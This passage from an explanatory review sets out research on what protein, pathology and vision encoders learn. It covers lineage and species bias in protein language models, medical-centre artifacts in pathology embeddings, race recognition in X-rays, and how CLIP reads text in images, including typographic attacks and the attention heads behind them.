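| 3,096 | Structural motifs |
| 2,984 | Ligand-binding sites |
| 2,254 | Domains |
| 1,938 | Membrane association |
| 1,431 | Disorder (stretches without a fixed shape) |
| 1,189 | Catalytic function |
| 1,003 | Interaction sites |
| 967 | Compositional bias (an unusual mix of amino acids) |
| 698 | Post-translational modifications (chemical changes to the finished chain) |
| 284 | Repeats |
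| 269 | Sequence motifs |

None of the categories that Hu and colleagues name is for an organism or lineage. The named categories cover 16,113 features, leaving 271 for the three unnamed ones. Even if all three concerned lineage, they would hold only 1.7% of the features. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* likewise describes the features by level of protein structure and by biochemical and catalytic motifs.

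The labelling procedure could easily miss features for lineage, so ESMC may still have them. Yoo describes the procedure in *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a lecture on the preprint that introduced the features. GPT-5 agents examined the Swiss-Prot proteins that activated a feature most, along with their secondary structure and functional annotations, then proposed a description and tested it on other proteins. This evidence favours descriptions of structure and function.

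Giving each feature a single category also hides which organisms it responds to. If a feature responded to a type of helix only in fungal proteins, the agents could correctly label it a structural motif. Bacteria with GC-rich genomes tend to have proteins rich in alanine and arginine, and a feature for such proteins would fit under compositional bias. The written descriptions might mention the organisms, but a count of features in each category would not show them.

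The dictionary may also be too coarse. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* explains that a small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one can have separate features for different metals. Biohub trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features but wrote descriptions only for the one with 16,384. The published table, *ESMC SAE Features*, shows that even the rarest of these is active in about 1.4 million proteins, or roughly one in 150 of those in UniRef90. A feature active in only one genus would almost certainly be much rarer. Some information may not appear in any SAE. *Weird features in protein LLMs*, which directly compares activations at different positions, argues that the smallest ESMC has unusual features that SAEs might not capture reliably.

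The clearest candidates for lineage features in published inventories are features for single protein families, such as the beta-lactamase feature that Adams and colleagues found in ESM-2. Most beta-lactamases come from bacteria, so the feature is a good clue to bacterial origin. But it could respond only to the enzyme's sequence, in which case it should also fire on a very similar enzyme from another kind of organism. The Swiss-Prot annotations that Simon and Zou used would not show whether the feature responds to bacterial origin or only to sequence. Bigot and colleagues point out that these SAE studies did not examine viral proteins.

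Researchers could use the ESMC table to look for lineage features without new labels. The table has no column for organism, but it lists the 100 proteins that activate each feature most, and their database entries identify the organisms. Researchers could check whether one lineage is unusually common among these proteins, provided they compare each protein with others of the same family. For example, finding that 90 of the 100 proteins are bacterial members of one family would be strong evidence of a lineage feature if only half of the family's known members are bacterial, but no evidence if 90% are.

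Information about lineage could also be spread over many features, and a probe would be better at finding it. Hu and colleagues' enzymes all come from bacteria and archaea with known taxonomy, so the same data could be used to predict phylum. In their own test, they left out each of 60 enzyme subclasses in turn and predicted which of seven broad classes its members belonged to. Predictions from SAE features were right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for predictions from three-letter fragments of the sequence. A probe for phylum would similarly need to beat such fragments on protein families absent from its training data.

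## Traces of how the data were collected

A dataset artifact is a regularity that comes from how people collected or selected the data. If a tumour-grading model responds to the shade of a dye, it is responding to an artifact, because the signal would vanish if every laboratory used the same dye. The signal is biological if the model responds to a patient's age because ageing changes tissue, though it can be just as unwelcome. A practical test is whether the regularity would survive if people collected the data differently.

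Some findings partly reflect biology and partly reflect how the data were collected. In *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 13 models to predict which species a protein came from. They used the Meltome Atlas, a collection of measured protein unfolding temperatures. At each model's best layer, the Matthews correlation coefficient ranged from 0.708 for the smallest ESM-2 to 0.853 for the 600-million-parameter ESMC. They also trained probes to predict melting temperature, and the layers that did well on one task tended to do well on the other (an average correlation of 0.85).

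The two tasks overlap because a protein from a heat-loving bacterium has to stay folded in the heat. A temperature probe can therefore succeed partly by detecting the species, and a species probe can succeed partly by detecting heat stability. Heat stability is a biological property, but how well it identifies a species in this dataset depends on which organisms the researchers chose to measure. Testing temperature predictions within a single species would help separate heat stability from species identity.

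### Species bias in protein likelihoods

Protein engineers often estimate a protein's fitness, or how well it works, from the likelihood a protein language model assigns to its sequence. They score many possible mutations and keep those with the highest likelihood. Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, found that sequences from some species get systematically higher likelihoods, whatever the protein.

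To show this, one has to compare versions of the same protein, because some proteins are easier to predict than others in every species. Suppose a model gives these average log-likelihoods per residue:

| | Species A | Species B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein 1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| Protein 2 | −2.0 | −2.3 | −2.15 |

Subtracting each protein's average leaves +0.25 and −0.25 for the first protein and +0.15 and −0.15 for the second. Species A is 0.4 higher on average, and this constant difference accounts for 94% of the remaining variance.

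Ding and Steinhardt turned such comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The species whose version has the higher likelihood wins the comparison. On the usual chess scale, a species rated 200 points above another would win about 76% of the time. According to a summary by Valence Labs, a drug discovery research group, species explained 26% to 69% of the variance in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for protein type.

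Much of the bias follows from how many sequences each species has in the databases. A species also benefits from its relatives' sequences, since related proteins resemble each other. Ding and Steinhardt therefore weighted the counts by $d(i,j)$, the time since species $i$ and $j$ last shared an ancestor. If mutations accumulate at a fixed rate, the resemblance decays exponentially, and the effective count for species $i$ has the form

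$$\tilde{n}_i = \sum_j n_j\, e^{-\alpha\, d(i,j)}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of sequences from species $j$ and $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight falls. A species with only 10 sequences of its own, but with a relative that has 10,000 and a weight of 0.5, has an effective count of 5,010. A species with 1,000 sequences and no close relatives stays at 1,000. The weighted counts explained substantially more of the bias than the raw ones.

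Protein structure databases cover the tree of life very unevenly. Arcadia Science's *The known protein universe is phylogenetically biased* (2024) examines the 214 million proteins in the AlphaFold database of predicted structures. Of the 77 phyla on the evolutionary tree it used, 18 had every family represented in the database and 25 had no proteins in it. Bacteria dominate this database because biologists have sequenced so many bacterial genomes. Eukaryotes dominate the main archive of experimentally determined structures, probably because of the interest in human proteins.

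However, frequency alone cannot produce a large bias. Suppose a database has 100 times as many sequences from species A as from species B. Other things being equal, a perfect model of that database would give A's version of a protein a probability 100 times higher. That factor is spread over the whole sequence, so for a protein of 300 residues the difference in log-probability is $\ln(100)/300$, or about 0.015 per residue. Viral proteins are outnumbered by a similar factor, but the perplexities measured by Bigot and colleagues imply that their log-probability is about 1.6 per residue lower than that of older cellular proteins. Most of that gap must have another source. The model may have learned the well-sampled groups in more detail, which would be an artifact, or the proteins of the other group may vary more and be harder to predict, which would be a real biological difference.

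### What the bias does to protein design

Choosing mutations by likelihood may shift a heat-adapted protein towards the versions found in common laboratory species, which live at moderate temperatures. Ding and Steinhardt found that this bias can harm attempts to make proteins more heat-stable. *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* (Gordon, Lu and Abbeel, 2025) describes the same result as designs reverting to over-represented relatives. The risk is similar for proteins adapted to very salty conditions. Valence Labs suggests that the bias may matter less for proteins meant to work in humans, mice or *E. coli*.

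The drift does not happen in every design method. *HyperMPNN*, a study of heat-stable protein design, reports that when an ESM model redesigned proteins from heat-loving organisms, the new sequences closely matched the original amino acid frequencies. ProteinMPNN, which designs a sequence to fit a given three-dimensional structure, did not preserve those frequencies and produced almost the same composition whether the starting proteins came from heat-loving organisms or from *E. coli*.

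Models that work from structure seem to have a different bias. *Decoding the physicochemical basis of taxonomy preferences in protein design models* (2025) compares six architectures after controlling for measurable protein properties. Taxonomy still explained 19% to 25% of the variance in the preferences of models that use only sequences, but under 3% in models that use structures. These figures are not comparable with the 26% to 69% above, which control only for the type of protein. The structure-based models instead favour compact, stable proteins. This is also a selection effect, since such proteins are common among the structures that experimenters can solve. Fine-tuning ProteinMPNN on proteins from alkaline environments shifted its preferences towards the composition of those proteins.

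Gordon and colleagues used influence functions to trace likelihoods back to individual training sequences. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how its output would change if one training example counted for slightly more. For four well-known proteins, they compared a random sample of 10,000 training sequences with the results of a standard search for sequences similar to the protein. The search found some of the most influential sequences, and sequences that differed from the protein at more residues had less influence. This fits the idea that a species benefits from its relatives' data, although influence functions rely on approximations that can be poor for large networks.

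The team then looked at 217 deep mutational scans, experiments that each measure the effects of many mutations in one protein. ESM-2 and ProGen2 predicted these effects badly when they assigned the natural protein a low likelihood. Predictions improved as likelihood rose but worsened at the top of the range, especially in the largest models. Further training on a protein's relatives improved predictions for low-likelihood proteins but worsened them for high-likelihood ones.

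More data and larger models alone therefore do not solve the problem. *From Likelihood to Fitness* likewise reports that likelihood mixes fitness with ancestry and sampling bias, and that this mixing increases as models grow. The paper proposes averaging a mutation's score over related sequences, which partly cancels out the peculiarities of any one lineage. This improves the scores but does not change the model's likelihoods.

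### Species as a shortcut

A bias in likelihood affects anyone who uses the model directly. Readable species information can also mislead a classifier trained on top of the model, if species happens to predict the label.

*Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists* (2025) describes a case in data on which proteins bind to each other. The binding pairs come from databases and are almost always from the same species. Researchers often create the non-binding examples by combining proteins at random, so most of those pairs come from different species. Suppose a dataset covers ten species equally and half its pairs bind. A classifier that only checked whether the species matched would get every binding pair right and 90% of the random ones, so it would be 95% accurate without having learned anything about binding.

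The study found that embeddings reveal whether two proteins share a taxonomic origin. Performance fell markedly when both proteins in each non-binding pair came from the same species, which removed this shortcut. Models trained on these corrected data still did better than models trained on one species, so data from many species remained useful.

*Taxonomy-aware, disorder-matched benchmarking of phase-separating protein predictors* examines a benchmark for predicting which proteins condense into droplets inside cells. Mammalian proteins made up 63.4% of the positive examples, while bacterial and archaeal proteins made up 51.7% of the negative ones. A predictor could therefore score well partly by distinguishing mammalian proteins from microbial ones.

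### The hospital in a tissue slide

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained with dyes and scanned. Pathology foundation models are vision encoders trained, mostly without labels, on small tiles cut from these scans. Laboratories use different dyes, procedures and scanners, so their images differ.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured whether such models group images more by cancer type or by medical centre. For each of $n$ images, they found the $k$ images with the most similar embeddings. If $b_i$ of these neighbours share the cancer type of image $i$ and $m_i$ come from the same centre, the robustness index is

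$$R_k = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n}{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}$$

If five of an image's ten neighbours share its cancer type and seven come from the same centre, the index for that image alone is 5/7, or about 0.71.

The dataset contained 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five centres, though not every combination of the two. With $k$ = 50, Virchow2 was the only one of the ten foundation models to score above 1, with an index of 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Two random patches in this dataset share a cancer type about 21% of the time and a centre about 21% of the time, so a random arrangement would also give an index of 1.

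Linear classifiers on the embeddings identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model, and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. The models that did best on cancer type also tended to do best on the centre. De Jong and colleagues suspect that some of the accuracy on cancer type comes from recognising the centre, but a more capable encoder may simply retain more information about both.

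Their analysis of errors is better evidence that the centre affects predictions. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. They used only breast and colon cancer, which had patches from all five centres, so a misleading neighbour should share the patch's centre one time in five by chance. With Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the patch more than 95% of the time. The pattern was weaker in other models.

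A nearest-neighbour classifier has to rely on whatever organises the embeddings, but a linear classifier could in principle ignore the centre. De Jong and colleagues found that linear classifiers tended to fail on the same patches as nearest-neighbour classifiers. This only suggests that the centre affects linear classifiers too, because a patch may be hard for both kinds of classifier for another reason.

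### Two indices with one name

Kömen and colleagues later built PathoROB, a public benchmark that covers 28 biological classes and 34 centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models tested on PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877. These scores are not directly comparable with Virchow2's earlier 1.2 because PathoROB calculates its index differently.

PathoROB ignores neighbours that match an image in both respects or in neither. It counts $SO$, the neighbours with the same biology from another centre, and $OS$, the neighbours with other biology from the same centre. The index is the share

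$$\frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

which runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the point of balance. The original ratio has no upper limit and balances at 1. Three hypothetical images with ten neighbours each show how the two versions differ:

| Neighbours | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same biology, same centre | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Same biology, other centre | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Other biology, same centre | 3 | 1 | 2 |
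| Other biology, other centre | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Original ratio | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.75 |
| PathoROB share | 0.25 | 0 | 0.71 |

A value of 0.71 means that the centre dominates on the original scale but biology dominates on the later one. No formula converts values from one scale to the other, because the ratio also depends on neighbours that match in both centre and biology, which pull it towards 1, as they do for image B. De Jong and colleagues took ten patches from each slide, so patches from the same slide could have had this effect in their data.

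In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) criticise the later version because it ignores any image whose neighbours each match it in both respects or in neither. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images that is part of PathoROB, only 10% to 46% of images contributed, depending on the model, so the benchmark scored different models on different images. Grisi and colleagues instead search outward from each image until they find five neighbours of type $SO$ and five of type $OS$, then compare the average distances to the two groups. Their measure is positive if the $SO$ neighbours, which match the image in biology, are closer on average.

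For 13 of 20 pathology models, the typical Camelyon image had a positive value. But the centre dominated for some images in every model, from 9% of images in GenBio-PathFM to 99% in Hibou-L. A nearest-neighbour probe identified the centre with 91% to 100% accuracy, and the models on which it was most accurate were the least robust on all the measures.

Grisi and colleagues also included DINOv2, trained on general photographs, as a control. The centre could be predicted from its embeddings with 91% accuracy, and it was more robust than most of the lower-ranked pathology models, including Phikon and UNI. A model's embeddings can therefore carry information about the centre without specialised training on tissue. The centre was easier to predict from most of the pathology models than from DINOv2, which suggests that training on slides often strengthens the signal, though the models also differ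 in size and design.

### Slides within one hospital

Some of what seems to be a hospital's signature may belong to a single slide or patient. Ebbert and Della Corte used nine prostate biopsies from nine patients at one hospital, and tested whether seven models' embeddings could be used to identify which slide a patch came from. Accuracy was 81% to 90%, compared with 11% by chance. Because each patient had only one slide, the experiment cannot separate differences in staining between slides from differences in tissue between patients.

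They also trained classifiers to recognise Gleason patterns, the growth patterns that pathologists use to grade prostate cancer. Accuracy was 72% to 80% when training and test patches came from the same slide, but 47% to 60% on slides left out of training. Slide identity explains only part of this drop, because some slides consist mostly of one pattern, which also helps a classifier trained on the same slide. Judging by the published patch counts, always answering "pattern 4" would score about 46% on average across the left-out slides, and most of the models scored only slightly higher.

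HistoEncoder, a model trained only on prostate tissue, performed best on new slides, even though its representations made it easiest to identify which slide a sample came from. Encoding slide identity therefore does not by itself make a model generalise badly.

### Attempts at repair

Making models larger has limited benefits. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology models under eleven realistic image changes and found that mid-sized models held up as well as larger ones or better. Ebbert and Della Corte report that in PathoROB, models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692). Kömen and colleagues standardised the stain colours and then corrected the embeddings for differences between centres, but even together these steps did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

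The most successful repair so far changes the model itself. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, all at or affiliated with the company Waiv, trained ten existing models further to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. On PathoROB's scale, the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 |
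| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 |

Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon images clustered by the centre the images came from, and the clusters bore no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. After fine-tuning, they clustered by the presence of cancer, with almost no relation to the centre. None of the five Camelyon centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning, so the improvement extends to new laboratories.

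The repair did not make the models worse at their other tasks. Average scores on 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Predictions of gene activity improved for nine of the ten models and were almost unchanged for the other.

Some models remain far from robust. Phikon's index on Camelyon rose only from 0.011 to 0.244, so the centre still dominates there. The index measures only which images are closest together, so even when it is higher, a linear probe might still find the centre along a direction that contributes little to distances.

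### Race in medical images

It is harder to tell whether networks that predict race are detecting an artifact or biology. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. On X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on data from other hospitals. Medical experts cannot identify race from these images by eye. The team tested several explanations, but body mass index, for example, predicted race barely better than chance. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that people could not recognise them as X-rays.

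These networks were trained to predict race, so the result shows that the images contain this information, but not that a model trained for another task would encode it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to detect disease. Race could also be predicted from these networks' activations, and networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. Reducing this information narrowed the differences on data from the original hospitals, but often not on data from new ones.

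Networks can predict race from chest x-rays partly because of how staff take and process the images. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found that varying the field of view or the range of intensities displayed changed a network's predictions of race. Adjusting for such factors also reduced a diagnostic model's tendency to miss disease more often in some groups.

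Technical settings explain only some of the information about race in X-rays. Bodies may also differ on average between groups in ways that affect an image. Self-reported race is also a social category that influences which hospital a patient attends and how early a disease is found. Two hospitals with identical machines could therefore still produce images that differ by race.

### Why self-supervised training keeps artifacts

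Self-supervised training gives a model a task made from the data itself, such as filling in hidden parts of an input. Grisi and colleagues explain that this rewards the model for capturing recurring structure, and that stains and scanners produce structure that recurs as reliably as biological structure.

Many vision encoders, including most recent pathology models, learn partly by giving similar embeddings to two crops of the same image. The crops may show different cells, but they share a stain and scanner. Suppose a model has to pick the matching crop from 64 images, eight from each of eight hospitals. Choosing among 64 images takes 6 bits of information. Recognising the hospital narrows the choice to eight, which provides 3 of those bits without using anything about the tissue. Real training objectives differ, but a feature that both crops share helps in much the same way.

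Developers can weaken this incentive by randomly changing the colours of each crop, so that matching by colour no longer works. This removes only the regularities that somebody thought to disrupt, and changing the colours would leave differences in scanner sharpness intact. Removing everything that differs between hospitals would probably also remove some information about disease. Some hospitals treat more advanced cancers than others, so, as de Jong and colleagues argue, the directions that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode disease.

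## Reading written words in images

Photographs contain a great deal of writing, on signs, packaging, screens and watermarks. A vision encoder receives it as patterns of pixels like any other. But a word also has a meaning that its shape does not reveal, since nothing about the letters of "horse" looks like a horse. Claims that an encoder can read may therefore refer to any of three abilities:

- Detecting text means distinguishing images that contain writing from images that do not.
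- Telling words apart means that "horse" and "house" produce consistently different activations, whatever the font, size or position.
- Linking a word to its meaning means that the written word "horse" produces activations similar to those for a photograph of a horse.

A model can detect text without telling words apart, just as a person can recognise Arabic script without knowing its letters. A model can also tell thousands of words apart without linking any of them to a meaning. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) notes that research on human literacy similarly distinguishes decoding written symbols from comprehending them.

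### Text detectors and typographic attacks

A network can learn to detect text without training on captions. Yosinski and colleagues reported in 2015 that an object classifier had text detectors, although none of its classes was text. But ImageNet, the usual training set for such classifiers, has classes for menus, street signs and book jackets, so detecting writing helps with classification. The finding does not show that the network could tell one word from another.

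Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found evidence of all three abilities in CLIP. Some of its neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to related words. For example, one responds to images of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". The team also carried out the first typographic attacks, in which writing added to a picture changes how a model classifies it. When they stuck a label saying "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

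CLIP classifies an image by choosing the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's, and here both "apple" and "iPod" match something in the picture. The error shows that the written word had more influence on that choice than the fruit did, but CLIP may still have detected the apple.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI blamed this weakness on training with images and text together. Reading the writing in images helps CLIP match them to their captions during training. Karki and colleagues cite earlier work which found that about half of CLIP's training images contain writing, and that most of those images have captions repeating it.

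### How writing reaches CLIP's output

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how a written word affects CLIP's output. They printed the name of a wrong class somewhere on each photograph in ImageNet-100, a dataset covering 100 kinds of animals and objects. At every layer of several CLIP models, they trained one linear probe to predict the object and another to predict the printed name. Both probes used only the CLS token, from which CLIP produces its image embedding.

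The probe for the printed name was more than 99% accurate at the last layer of every model. Its accuracy was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, while accuracy for the object improved gradually. CLIP can therefore tell at least these 100 words apart. The probes do not test whether CLIP links the words to meanings, because a probe could learn to tell 100 meaningless shapes apart in the same way.

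Attention heads move information between positions, so some of them must carry the word from the image patches to the CLS token. To find them, Hufe and colleagues calculated a typographic attention score. If $A_t$ is the attention that the CLS token pays to patch $t$ through a given head, the score for one image is

$$T = \frac{\sum_{t\, \in\, \text{text}} A_t}{\sum_{\text{all patches}} A_t}$$

The team added up this ratio over 10,000 photographs with words printed across the bottom two rows of patches. For example, a head that puts 40% of its attention on the CLS token, 45% on patches with text and 15% on other patches has a ratio of 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 14 × 14 grid of patches would have a ratio of 2/14, or about 0.14.

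In the smallest model, a few heads scored far above the rest, all in the second half of the network. The probe for the printed name began to improve rapidly only after these heads. The highest-scoring head also works as a text detector. It attends more to the patches when an image contains writing, and this difference alone separated images with printed names from the originals with an AUC of 0.887. Many of the originals it seemed to misclassify contained watermarks or copyright tags.

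A head may attend to text without affecting the output, so Hufe and colleagues removed heads and measured the result:

1. Rank all heads by their typographic attention score.
2. Starting from the top, set a head's contribution to the CLS token to zero, leaving the patches unchanged.
3. Keep the head switched off if this improves accuracy on images with printed names, and otherwise restore it.
4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

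The procedure removed at most 10.1% of a model's heads. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the removal. Word recognition is the share of photographed words that the model correctly picks from a short list.

| CLIP model | Heads removed | Images with a wrong word | Ordinary images | Word recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
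| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Removing the heads raised accuracy on images with a wrong word by up to 22 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one point. Since word recognition dropped sharply and object recognition did not, the heads seem fairly specific to writing. Removing the heads also raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points on 1,000 photographs with handwritten words on sticky notes.

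Text also influences CLIP through parts of the model other than these heads. Hufe and colleagues found that removing the heads recovered 67% to 92% as much accuracy as blurring the printed words before giving the images to CLIP, depending on the model. The models could still recognise many words after the heads were removed. Because the procedure changes only the CLS token, the patches keep their information about text, which a language model connected to them could still use.

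### Heads that respond to script

A head's attention shows where it takes information from, but not what it passes on. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a separate sparse dictionary on the output of each attention head in the last fifth of CLIP's layers. Each dictionary works like an SAE, except that it learns to predict what the whole attention layer adds to the residual stream. Since each feature belongs to one head, they could characterise a head by its features.

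A feature's clarity score is the average similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that most activate it. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images look alike, while a feature for text scores low because its images may share nothing but writing. The text attribution score uses images with words added along one edge, and compares how much a feature depends on the patches with text and on the other patches. It runs from 0 to 1, with high values for features that depend on text.

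In the late layers, heads whose features had high average text attribution tended to have low average clarity. Liu, Ye and colleagues call these heads lexical and those at the other extreme semantic. "Semantic" here refers to the appearance of objects, so the distinction is between writing and objects, not between a word's form and its meaning.

To test the lexical heads, the team made the CLS token attend only to itself in those heads, which blocks information from the patches. On a set of photographs with handwritten labels, average accuracy across five CLIP models rose from 45.6% to 82.4% when the team chose heads by clarity, compared with 63.7% with Dyslexify. Average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81.5% to 80.5%, although the largest model lost 3.3 points. Switching off each head only when its output was unusually strong reduced the average loss to about 0.2 points.

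Removing random heads was much less effective. For each model, the team drew 20 random sets of the same size from the same layers. The average change in accuracy on images with added text ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points. But for the largest model, removing the best random set raised accuracy on images with added text by 12.6 points, almost as much as the 12.8 from removing the chosen heads.

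"Lexical" may also be too strong a name for these heads. When Liu, Ye and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the text attribution score ranked the heads in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.978 in the smallest model and 0.794 in a larger one. The score therefore identifies heads that respond to script, whether or not it forms readable words. In the smallest model, rankings from blank or solid borders predicted the effect of removing each head about as well as rankings from real words did, so some of its lexical heads may simply attend to the edges of images.

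The features inside these heads are better evidence that CLIP tells words apart. The team took images of 100 different words and looked at the ten that most activated each text feature. For 69% of text features in the last layer of the smallest model, at least five of those ten images contained the same word. Many features evidently respond to particular words, even though the method for finding the heads detects only script.

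The heads can be located without separate dictionaries. Ranking heads by text attribution worked about as well with one dictionary trained on all heads together, and a simple gradient measure without any dictionary worked better. The separate dictionaries mainly helped the clarity score, which requires no added text. The results were much weaker in vision encoders within larger vision-language models. In the Gemma 3 family, suppressing the chosen heads improved answers by about one percentage point, but suppressing random heads worked equally well on two of three difficulty levels. In InternVL3.5, suppressing the chosen heads had no clear effect.

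### Web-DINO's text scores

CLIP's training captions often repeat the words in an image, so it would be more surprising if an encoder learned to read from images alone. Web-DINO learned without captions, by matching crops of the same image.

Fan and colleagues suspected that such encoders learn about text from web images because so many of the images contain it. To test this, they used a small vision-language model to filter 2 billion web images. One filter kept the 50.3% with any readable text, and a stricter one kept the 1.3% with charts, tables or documents. They trained an encoder with 2 billion parameters on each set and, as before, connected it to a language model, which answered questions about signs, documents and charts. Each encoder saw 2 billion images in total, counting repeats, so the one trained on the smallest set saw each of its approximately 26 million images about 77 times.

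The first column of scores below is the average of the other four, which are separate sets of questions.

| Encoder and training images | Average | Charts (ChartQA) | Text recognition (OCRBench) | Text in photographs (TextVQA) | Documents (DocVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 36.1 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 |
| Web-DINO, all images | 26.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 |
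| Web-DINO, images with text | 33.2 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents | 40.4 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 |

Changing only the selection of images raised Web-DINO's average by 13.6 points and put it above CLIP. This is strong evidence that the training data matter for reading. The evidence that captions are unnecessary is weaker, because Fan and colleagues trained this CLIP model only on the unfiltered images, and filtering might have improved it too. Web-DINO's lead comes from charts and documents, where layout matters as well as words. It remained behind CLIP on text recognition and was about level on text in photographs.

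On the same four sets of questions, the average score for encoders trained on unfiltered web images rose from 23.3 at 1 billion parameters to 30.2 at 5 billion. The average for encoders trained on ImageNet, which contains much less writing, rose only from 20.3 to 21.0. More training also helped. An encoder with 7 billion parameters reached 39.4 after seeing 8 billion unfiltered web images, counting repeats.

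### What the language model contributes

These scores measure the whole system, so some of the ability may come from the language model. Fan and colleagues first trained a small adapter to convert the encoder's activations into inputs for Llama 3 8B. They then trained the adapter and the language model together on millions of questions and answers about images. They kept the encoder frozen throughout, so any information about the letters in an image had to be in its activations already.

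The language model can still contribute by guessing an answer from the question and the rest of the scene, for example that a red octagonal sign says "stop". It can also learn during fine-tuning which activations correspond to which letters. In that respect the system works like a very large probe trained on labelled examples of reading. A high score shows that the text can be read from the encoder's activations, but not that the encoder has features for words or links them to meanings.

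Encoders that learned little about text give a rough estimate of how well a system can score by guessing. The ImageNet encoder with 2 billion parameters averaged 20.6, including 45.6 on text in photographs but only 4.4 on text recognition. If a system can score 20.6 with almost no reading by its encoder, training on all web images added about 6 points, training on charts and documents about 20, and CLIP's training about 15. By this measure, filtering roughly tripled the encoder's contribution. The score from guessing alone may be lower, since an ImageNet encoder may have learned something about text. Testing the language model with a randomly initialised encoder, or with no image, would settle this.

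*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) examines how the language model inside a vision-language system transcribes text from images. In two generations of the Qwen vision-language models, transcription depends on a small set of attention heads that overlap with those the model uses to retrieve and copy information in general. Specialised training changed how much each head mattered, but mostly the same heads remained involved. The language model thus seems to transcribe using a general ability to copy, which it can apply only if the encoder supplies information about the text.

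Fan and colleagues also compared Web-DINO with language models not trained on images. Using pictures and captions from Wikipedia, they measured whether pictures with similar embeddings also had captions with similar embeddings in a Llama model. This alignment was higher for Web-DINO than for the original DINOv2. It rose slightly with the size of the encoder and more clearly with the number of images processed during training. Fan and colleagues suggest that this alignment is why encoders trained without captions work well with language models.

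But the captions describe what a picture shows and may leave out any words written in it. Two photographs of castles may have similar embeddings because castles look alike, and similar captions because both captions mention castles. The alignment is therefore evidence about how the encoder arranges visual subjects, but it does not show that the encoder links written words to those subjects.

### Matching words to things without a language model

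Karki and colleagues tested for such links directly. They used photographs of 143 kinds of object and made images of the objects' names in varied fonts and sizes, on varied backgrounds. They trained a linear classifier to identify the objects from an encoder's activations for the photographs, then tested it on the images of names. They also trained a classifier on the names and tested it on the photographs. Either classifier can succeed only if the encoder represents the written word "horse" and a photograph of a horse in similar ways.

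They compared three encoders with about 1 billion parameters: a version of CLIP, Web-DINO, and a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. In CLIP, object recognition began to improve steeply about 40% of the way through the layers and word recognition about 60% of the way through. Transfer between words and photographs rose noticeably only in the last tenth of the layers. The other two encoders also became good at recognising objects and words, but transfer stayed close to chance at every layer, so they could tell words apart without linking them to their meanings.

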